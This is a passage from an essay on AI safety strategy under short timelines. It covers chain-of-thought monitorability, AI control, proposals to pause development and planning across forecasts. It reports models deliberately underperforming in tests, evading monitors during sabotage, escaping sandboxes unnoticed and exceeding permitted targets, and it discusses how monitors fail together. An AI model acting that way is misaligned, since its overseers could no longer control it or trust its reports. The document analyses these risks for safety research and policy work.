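The plan thus leaves much of the foundational work for AI to do later. It depends heavily on the condition about scheming, because an untrustworthy AI researcher would be doing that work too.

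### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard

Most of the plan's monitoring depends on its first item, which is in worse shape now than when Hobbhahn wrote. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a language model can take a problem only so far in one step of computation. To go further, it writes down an intermediate result and takes that text in as new input. This text is the model's chain of thought, and people can read it. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described it in its subtitle as "a new and fragile opportunity".

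In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Press reports said that its design repeats internal computation in a loop so that the model can reason more before it writes anything, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist told *Fortune* that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the chief scientist had also co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

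OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

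AISI's measurements support the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on them, reports that Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for all models tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests cannot show how often models do this without being told.

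*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this safeguard to work. The model must need written reasoning for hard problems, the text must be readable, it must reflect the real computation, a monitor must be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and it must add something beyond what the model's actions show. The 40-minute result concerns the first condition. The second, readability, has held up better. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of past models. But when OpenAI published reasoning from misbehaving agents this year, it added plain-language translations, presumably because readers could not follow the original.

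The evidence on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation is mixed. Anthropic's tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI found Astra less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. Models that can deliberately control their written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. OpenAI measured a substantial increase in this ability in Astra, and Anthropic measured a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon after adjusting for the length of the text. The companies use different tests, so nobody can yet rank their models.

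Hobbhahn had planned for this. If reasoning stopped being legible, he wanted developers to announce it at once and switch to relying mainly on control methods that do not require reading it. Developers have been fairly open, but control is also getting harder. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

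These percentages leave out the runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works much of the time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

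Hobbhahn suspected in 2025 that his plan was inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman see a similar problem among competitors, each of which may hesitate to make those sacrifices without knowing that the others will. OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for its disclosure, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, but still released Astra.

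### Progress on the other items

Monitoring has spread. OpenAI now monitors the full record of its internal use of Astra and similar models, including their reasoning, and has extended monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools. Hobbhahn had asked companies to prioritize monitoring internal use. But adoption came too late for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught if it had been running. Davies and Bearman add that METR exposed gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring when it tested the system by attacking it.

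Evaluators are struggling to keep up with new AI models. Axios reported in July that fast development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on them just as the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. Apollo's researchers had already shown how hard it is to test for scheming. In March 2025 they found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment test, and in July 2025 they reported that their tests for early signs of scheming had predicted scheming itself poorly.

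Some test results have improved a great deal. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI found that Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flags are weaker evidence than the first test, because a reviewer who relies on Astra's reasoning will find less to flag if Astra writes down less that is incriminating, even if its conduct is the same. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

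Outsiders can't easily tell how close any company is to meeting Hobbhahn's security condition. OpenAI lists stricter isolation and encryption of stored models among its new measures but does not place them on the RAND scale. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that Google's own framework put its standard security below level three. Meanwhile, the need for security has grown. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Some security measures take years to build, and Hobbhahn warned that companies would have them in time only if they started before it seemed necessary.

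### What if governments act?

A commenter called Akash raised the main objection to the plan, which is that it leaves nearly everything to the companies. Akash thought it reasonable to assume that governments will not react in time, but pointed out that this assumption excludes all the work that could make them react or help them react well. Akash sketched an alternative that instead assumes technical tools will not be enough and government oversight is the main hope.

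That plan would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and briefings for senior officials by named people who have practised answering objections. Companies that fall behind would need to decide in advance whether to merge with a rival that begins to automate AI research or jointly press the government to step in. Governments would prepare to detect and respond to emergencies. Experts would also have proposals ready for a national or international AI project, and for ways to verify that others keep to the rules, in case officials suddenly wanted them.

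Akash takes this seriously because government attention is hard to predict. ChatGPT drew far more of it than many people had expected, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led quickly to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see such a plan in full. Several have appeared since. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, that August.

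Other commenters asked what would happen beyond the leading company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out. If rivals are that close, a company with a trustworthy AI researcher has about nine weeks before somebody else may have an untrustworthy one. Safety research inside the leading company does not address that risk, but a government might. One participant argued that governments could not control AI either if progress came mainly from algorithms, because ideas leak more easily than weights, and another put the chance of that situation at about 80%. In that case, technical safety and defences against misuse would be the better investments. The choice between the two plans therefore depends partly on whether computing power, which a government can track, remains the main constraint.

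The two plans can share some projects. Hobbhahn also asks for demonstrations that officials and voters will understand, so a team that builds a convincing demonstration contributes to both plans.

### Are the available techniques strong enough?

A deeper objection is that a plan made only of techniques that are ready, or nearly so, may not be enough. One reply to Hobbhahn complained that he says little about alignment itself, meaning how to give a model the right aims. Control can eventually fail, and detecting a scheming model helps only if somebody then stops using it, which a company or government under competitive pressure might not do. The same commenter remarked that people who work on the theory of agents usually have no plan for short timelines, because they assume that everyone dies in them.

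Another commenter thought Hobbhahn was too gloomy, arguing that readable, faithful reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first AI researcher from scheming successfully, even with no other form of control. Hobbhahn partly conceded, saying he had not meant that catastrophe was certain if any item in the first layer was missing, only that the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept. The commenter's confidence depended on reasoning being readable and faithful, and that assumption has since weakened.

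Hobbhahn called his plan a "throw the kitchen sink" approach with almost no theoretical grounding, and did not think its suggestions were anywhere near sufficient. The plan sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not estimate how much each measure would reduce risk. Its security condition may also be too low. One reader noted that security level four would not stop the most capable states if they made stealing the weights a top priority, and that companies could hardly reach level five alone in two or three years.

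The weakness Hobbhahn describes most carefully is that the measures might fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same action only 4% of the time, but if they always miss the same actions, the figure stays at 20%. He wanted experiments to find out which case is closer to the truth, for instance by checking whether probes miss the same behaviour as monitors that read only text. The question is more pressing for models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because this weakens the reasoning monitors, the search for scheming in real transcripts and the tests of whether reasoning is faithful, all at once.

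## The case for slowing AI development first

Hobbhahn doubted that his plan would be enough, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Another approach is to slow AI development so that safety work has more time. People who favour this can still value safety research, but they think most of it will finish too late at the present pace, so the most valuable project is one that delays superintelligence.

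### What a delay does for other projects

Suppose a pause stops AI progress completely for one year, starting now, and the yearly chance of transformative AI then returns to its old level. A project with a lead time of *d* years, where *d* is at least 1, has only *d* − 1 years in which transformative AI could arrive before it is ready. Its chance of being in time rises from 2^(−*d*/*m*) to 2^(−(*d* − 1)/*m*), where *m* is the median number of years until transformative AI without a pause. The pause therefore multiplies that chance by 2^(1/*m*), which is 1.41 with a two-year median and 1.06 with a 12-year median.

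If development instead runs at half speed indefinitely, a two-year median becomes four years, and the slowest projects gain most. The table shows both effects on the three invented projects, using their planned lead times and a two-year median.

| Project | No slowdown | One-year pause | Half speed indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test (1 year) | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Monitor (3 years) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
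| Theory (7 years) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

The pause adds 3.6 points across the three projects, or about 363 points if the field has 100 such sets under way. A campaign that costs as much as one project would then do more good than the test, the best of the three, if it raised the chance of a pause by just over one percentage point. With a 12-year median, it would have to raise the chance by about nine percentage points to beat the best project. The number of sets is invented, but the case for slowing AI first is much stronger for people with short timelines.

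The time gained from a pause can disappear if development catches up afterwards. If companies keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause, and progress then runs at double speed for a year, projects that finish after that year gain nothing. The start date matters too, because a pause that starts in three years comes too late to help the test or the monitor.

### Three routes to a pause within a year

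Jurkovic considers what happens if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself. In a substantial share of those cases, he argues, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. In his opinion, most non-technical people in AI safety are working on projects unlikely to pay off by then. He thinks they should probably switch to one of three routes:

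- persuading AI companies to pause or pace themselves without government involvement
- lobbying California for a law or an executive order
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach happens within six months.

*AI 183 pre post mortem* reports that OpenAI later published a post-mortem of that breach, which its models carried out in July, and that METR and Redwood Research contributed partial outside analyses. Häggström describes Christiano's takeover scenario as a far larger version of the same breach.

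There is no agreed scale for "ten times as severe", so campaigners could disagree about whether a new incident meets Jurkovic's condition. They would also need a draft bill and contacts in Washington before the incident happened, which means paying for preparations they may never use.

Jurkovic thinks technical workers can help slow AI development. Outside groups can measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early example. Without such measurements, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a pause. Evaluators inside companies can investigate incidents, misaligned models and hidden capabilities, and their findings might persuade others that a pause is necessary. Company employees can help by giving these evaluators access and staff time.

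Jurkovic would still keep some people working on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. Jurkovic would have others persuade companies to give up more for safety, for example by keeping their models' reasoning readable.

### Why pause before the danger is obvious?

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued for an early pause in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go full speed ahead without taking precautions that would slow them down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his longer-term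 view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Better security now would make a later pause possible. A company may discover halfway through an intelligence explosion that its models are going wrong. If China can steal the weights or the methods, the company may feel unable to stop because doing so would give China the lead.

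A pause with this aim would end once the aim was met, but it might not be short, because Hobbhahn doubts that companies could reach the top security level soon. Mowshowitz's summary also makes alignment a condition for resuming, which could make the pause much longer. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the companies mostly hope that AI will find the answer during the intelligence explosion.

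### Problems that research may not solve in time

Even if people could control superintelligence, other dangers would remain. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens lists several, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment, moral error and a gradual loss of human influence. He argues that if transformative AI comes within a decade, research won't solve these problems before it arrives.

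He thinks nobody can tell how much progress they are making on these problems, and he points to similar questions in philosophy that have advanced little in 300 years. There are also several such problems, and failing to solve even one could be catastrophic. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%.

One commenter thought most of the problems on Dickens's list were easier to solve than Dickens suggested, and that some were really governance problems. Another argued that a superintelligence with the right values would probably solve the rest by itself. A reply distinguished an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it from one that does what people want. Almost all alignment work aims at the second kind, which might leave the problems on the list unsolved.

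Dickens considers a plan to build human-level AI first and use it to work on these problems. This plan would also require preparing now for a pause, because AI will probably be good at AI research before it is good at philosophy. Without a pause, an intelligence explosion would then come before AI was good enough at philosophy to help.

He concludes that pausing is the best answer, but he has two doubts. A pause may be unachievable, and it may not help, because most people care little about some of these problems and an aligned superintelligence might handle them better. The second doubt points to a gap in the argument, since the arithmetic above holds only if people use the extra time for projects that work.

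In a survey of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens recommends moving effort from policy research to advocacy. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. His top suggestions include talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing legislation. Both could produce something within months, though a draft bill would still be far from becoming law.

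### What a longer slowdown would look like

The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes how a slowdown could lead to safe superintelligence. It is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
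2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. The plan's authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to have ready.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds.
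5. They use those AIs, in data centres built to prevent escape, to work on alignment. They hand over some powers of government only when they are very certain that the AIs are safe, perhaps around 2040.

China might agree to a slowdown because it shares some of the same fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Each side can check where the other's chips are and what they are running, so neither has to trust the other.

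The paper also argues against going too slowly, because arms agreements often collapse. The United States and Russia let New START expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Better hardware and algorithms would also make secret projects easier.

The inspection technology alone would take longer than Jurkovic's 6 to 12 months. The group's current proposal, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while their government tries to slow China down.

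### What companies have offered

Companies can act faster than legislatures. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories said these tools did not yet exist. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI capabilities should improve more slowly. OpenAI also wants pacing, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

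Anthropic has something much milder than a pause in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He suggests a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

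Lifland's group modelled how much such measures would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last column shows the result of the earlier formula with a two-year median.

| Measure | Median delay | Rise in the value of slower projects |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days | 0.2% |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | 4 weeks | 3% |
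| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 11–16% |
| Complete one-year pause, for comparison | 1 year | 41% |

The estimate for the pretraining delay covers "dangerous capabilities" in general, and the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. All these figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that companies have so far offered weeks of delay, much less than Jurkovic's argument requires.

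Companies may resist anything stronger. themayadecline (2026) argues in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* that any effective limit will cut companies' profits, so campaigners shouldn't expect them to remain allies. Anthropic's recent share offering increases the pressure to protect profits. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If outside evaluators found strong evidence of danger, it would at least test that promise, which supports Jurkovic's advice to technical workers.

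### California's early start

California can force companies to slow AI development more than they would choose to. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for advanced AI research, and make them wait before using new models for that research. The bill does not yet specify the limit or the length of the wait.

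In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They advised one of its sponsors on it, so they are not neutral, but they are frank about its weaknesses. The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and algorithms are improving so fast that new models below that threshold may soon outperform older, larger ones. Companies could then do their research with exempt models. Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power would not start until October 2028. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and the other members' medians fall later that year.

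Even the April date requires unusual speed. California bills normally take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A bill can take effect sooner if it has an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The other routes to an earlier start are the budget, an executive order and emergency powers. The federal Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws.

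In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to prepare recommendations on outside auditors and emergency shutdowns, and his office had them by 18 November. According to *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), they included a cap on recursive self-improvement. The post's campaign aims to turn the recommendations into law through 23,552 phone calls to state legislators by 1 May. That target comes from a rough model based on the state's population, so it is less precise than it looks.

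Moses cites Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. If that is right, a few more capable people could make a noticeable difference. California legislation is the most promising of the three routes to a binding slowdown within a year, but it depends on a fast vote, the governor's support and fixes to the bill.

### Washington, the courts and Britain

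Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The newsletter *Transformer* judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though a bill would still need either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Representative Lori Trahan has already updated the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set minimum federal rules and recognise recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it is premature to give up on policy (*Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

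A bill can bring hearings and public pressure within a year even if it doesn't become law, but neither would stop a company. Jurkovic's condition of a major incident is sensible, because something must persuade both the president and Congress to act quickly. The White House can also act without Congress. Amodei credits it with encouraging outside evaluators across the industry and with taking steps towards an incident hotline with China. Those measures could help with a later agreement, but they don't slow development.

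A lawsuit could slow AI development without the president's support. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (*Claims Journal*, November 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further work on the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. A final judgment and appeals could easily take more than a year, so the suit would probably need an early court order to halt that work in time. The suit may be more useful for bringing out documents and testimony than for stopping development.

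Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek agreement on it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) does not propose a pause. The compact could be a step towards something like Plan A, but even if countries agree to it in 2027, they would still have to put it into practice.

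### Is a pause realistic?

The obvious objection is that policy work will not produce a pause. Dickens accepts that policy is unlikely to prevent extinction, but he thinks the same of technical research. He is more hopeful about policy because the public favours regulation, and because California's legislature passed a strong safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, adds that the US government could easily stop the race if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise to build superintelligence and they need machines worth tens of billions of dollars.

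Wiblin's argument shows that a pause is physically possible, but the main difficulty is political. Most voters who want slower AI development don't yet rank the issue highly. Still, the earlier calculation shows that a campaign can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed, provided it raises the chance of a useful slowdown by enough. Campaigners should be able to say which decision they expect to change.

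### What if rivals keep going?

Some people want safety-minded companies to stop developing AI immediately, whatever their rivals do. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects that less cautious companies would catch up and take more risks. A company can spend time and money on safety partly because it is ahead.

This is a strong argument against one company pausing alone. It is weaker against a law that binds all the leading American developers, although China would still be a competitor. Lifland concedes that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, so he wants an agreement and a fallback plan. Christiano's point about theft also means that a pause would give up less. If China can steal the best models anyway, racing ahead does not secure the lead, but spending a few months on security might.

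Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

### What if the forecast is wrong?

A campaign that ties its warning to a single year could lose credibility when that year ends. Jurkovic's forecasts show how easily this could happen. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) gave a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029 and called his predictions for 2025 a bit too bullish. A note added to the 2024 paper on 17 November, after METR's report, moved the median back to around the end of 2027.

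Campaigners can reduce the damage by stating probabilities. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at one in three, and his case for better security would still hold if it didn't. But slogans and headlines may give the date without the probability.

Dickens's evidence on whether advocacy backfires doesn't cover how the public reacts when a prominent forecast of catastrophe fails. The research he reviewed found that peaceful protests increased public support, and he believes earlier campaigns did harm mainly by making AI sound important, which encouraged people to build it. A campaign that needs support for several years should give more weight to the risk of losing it after a failed forecast than one that expects to win or lose by next autumn.

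### Could a pause come too early?

Patel opened the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil with another objection: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Political support might then fade before anyone had used the time well. Erdil thinks there is only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If he is right, a year-long pause in 2027 would probably end well before the most dangerous period.

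wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite, a pause that never really ends. Investment drives much of AI's progress, and once investors lose confidence it may be hard to win them back. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

KatjaGrace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that people are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as AI is supposed to be. An investment slump would also give safety researchers more time, so whether it counts against a pause depends partly on how much someone values getting superintelligence soon.

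One clear advantage of pausing later is that better AI could help researchers do more each month. But companies would have to be able to stop when that AI arrived. Christiano expects slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion to require painful sacrifices, especially while others can still steal the companies' work.

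## The case for spreading work over short and long timelines

Jurkovic wants most non-technical people in AI safety to switch to work that could bring about a pause within 6 to 12 months. If they all switched and AI then took another ten years to arrive, they would have abandoned institutions, research fields and careers that could have been ready in time. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, that people should plan for the whole range of arrival dates they find credible.

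### Planning for more than one date

Ord starts from the fact that experts still disagree about timelines. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth half the time.

In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but the chance of this happening by then was only 27%. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. By the same forecast, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

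Such forecasts may be weakest in their late years. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on 2 July 2026 and published in August, Rob Wiblin told Ord he suspected that forecasters who spend most of their time modelling fast scenarios have thought much less about slow ones. A forecast of 2050 might also reflect a war that delays AI rather than a technical obstacle. Ord replied that most planning depends on when AI will exist, which may be later than when companies could have built it. If governments ban superintelligence for ten years, slow projects gain those years, so long-term work is partly preparation for a successful pause.

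Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to the leaders of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though these would not be ready in time for an early eruption.

### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against AI arriving early from betting on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early. Betting means acting as though AI will come soon and neglecting work that helps only if it doesn't. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting.

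In a simple model, 100 people can each prepare for either early or late arrival of advanced AI, and each doubling of the number preparing for a given case adds the same amount of value. The best split is then in proportion to each case's probability multiplied by its importance. With a 30% chance of early arrival and equal importance, 30 people should prepare for it. If success in the early case counts twice as much, the weights become 0.6 and 0.7, and 46 people should prepare for it. That increase is a hedge, whereas assigning all 100 people to the early case would be a bet. Even with an 80% chance of early arrival and the same double weight, 11 people should still prepare for late arrival.

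Ord admits he does not know how the field divides its effort. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at short timelines than at long ones, but appeals are a poor guide to how people spend their time.

### What 2035 might look like

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects today's US president, leading companies and main technologies to still be in place. By 2035 the country will be in the presidential term after next. A collapse in investment might have ruined today's leading companies, and researchers might have replaced the transformer, the nine-year-old design behind today's language models. American export controls might have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. If unemployment were above 10%, voters might want slower AI for its own sake. Ord added in July that governments may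 by then have replaced companies as the leading AI developers.

In that world, a plan that depends on one company's goodwill could be useless, and a proposal with no political support today might have plenty. Ord therefore advises against giving up principles to please whoever is in charge now, and against making statements that would discredit the field if AI comes late. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news. That is poor advice for anyone working to a 2027 deadline, since one of Jurkovic's three routes depends on responding quickly to an incident.

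### Projects that need years

Several projects on Ord's list of long-term work can grow by drawing in more people: founding a research field, starting an organisation or company, building a movement, and training promising students. The others tend to pay off mainly near the end: writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate, making a major career change, and rising through a government or large organisation.

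Ord's main example of growth is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. About five years after he had the idea, dozens of people were working on it, and after 17 years more than 10,000 had joined. AI governance grew similarly. Ten years ago Ord had to ask Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, what the term meant, and now hundreds of people work in it.

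These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but not how often they do. Ord chose successes, and a fair estimate would also include the organisations that closed and the books that few people read. Most of Giving What We Can's growth came after its first five years, so a similar project would lose most of its benefit if AI arrived early.

Ord has changed his mind about whether there is time for another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including roughly a year at the publisher and another before enough readers act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In July he suggested that people give too much weight to the regret they would feel if AI arrived just as they finished a manuscript.

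Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. The guess depends heavily on his timeline forecast. With a 12-year median like his, a seven-year project needs to be only 1.5 times as good as one that takes effect immediately. With a two-year median, it needs to be about 11 times as good, so well under half of these options would remain the best.

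### The book example with newer forecasts

Forecasts have moved a great deal since Ord's essay. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion swung back before he published it. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz says this finding moved many people towards shorter timelines. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

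Tom Davidson was one of those who changed their minds. In July, Ord had quoted Davidson's rule of thumb that self-improving AI might fit five years of progress into one before levelling off. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

Experts still disagree. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how long a person would need for the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures support keeping a wide forecast, but METR's evidence is still a reason to move its centre from where it was in March. In July Ord's median was still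 2038, though he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The table applies newer forecasts to Ord's book. In the last column, the book is assumed to do ten times as much good as a project that takes effect at once, a multiplier Ord used in the interview. Every row except Ord's uses a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| Forecast | Share of the book's value kept | Value of a tenfold book (immediate project = 1) |
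|---|---|---|
| Ord: 20% within five years | 80% | 8 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gave it in July: median of four years | 42% | 4.2 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November, low end: 35% before 2028 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Middle of the same range: 50% before 2028 | 5% | 0.5 |
| High end: 65% before 2028 | 1% | 0.1 |

Of the forecasts, only Ord's would justify writing a book that is just twice as good as the immediate project. A book ten times as good remains the better choice until the chance of AI before 2028 reaches about 40%.

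The lower rows probably understate the value of some books. They concern AI that beats top experts, whereas Ord's forecast concerns AI that is already changing the world. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises Ord's view that even a superintelligent system might lack practical experience and need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If this delay gave a book on mass unemployment two extra years, the book would keep 32% of its value at the low end of the November range. A book on alignment would gain nothing, because its deadline comes before anyone builds such a system.

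The lower rows also leave almost no chance of a long delay. Suppose someone gives Ord's forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise accepts even odds of AI that beats experts before 2028. The book then keeps about 12% of its value, nearly two-thirds of it from the case in which Ord is right, and a book with a tenfold multiplier still narrowly wins with a score of 1.2. The unlikely slow case can therefore determine the choice, which is the strongest argument for planning across the whole range. That argument holds only if the multiplier is about ten, and Ord says such multipliers are not uncommon but offers no data.

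### Is the field hedging at all?

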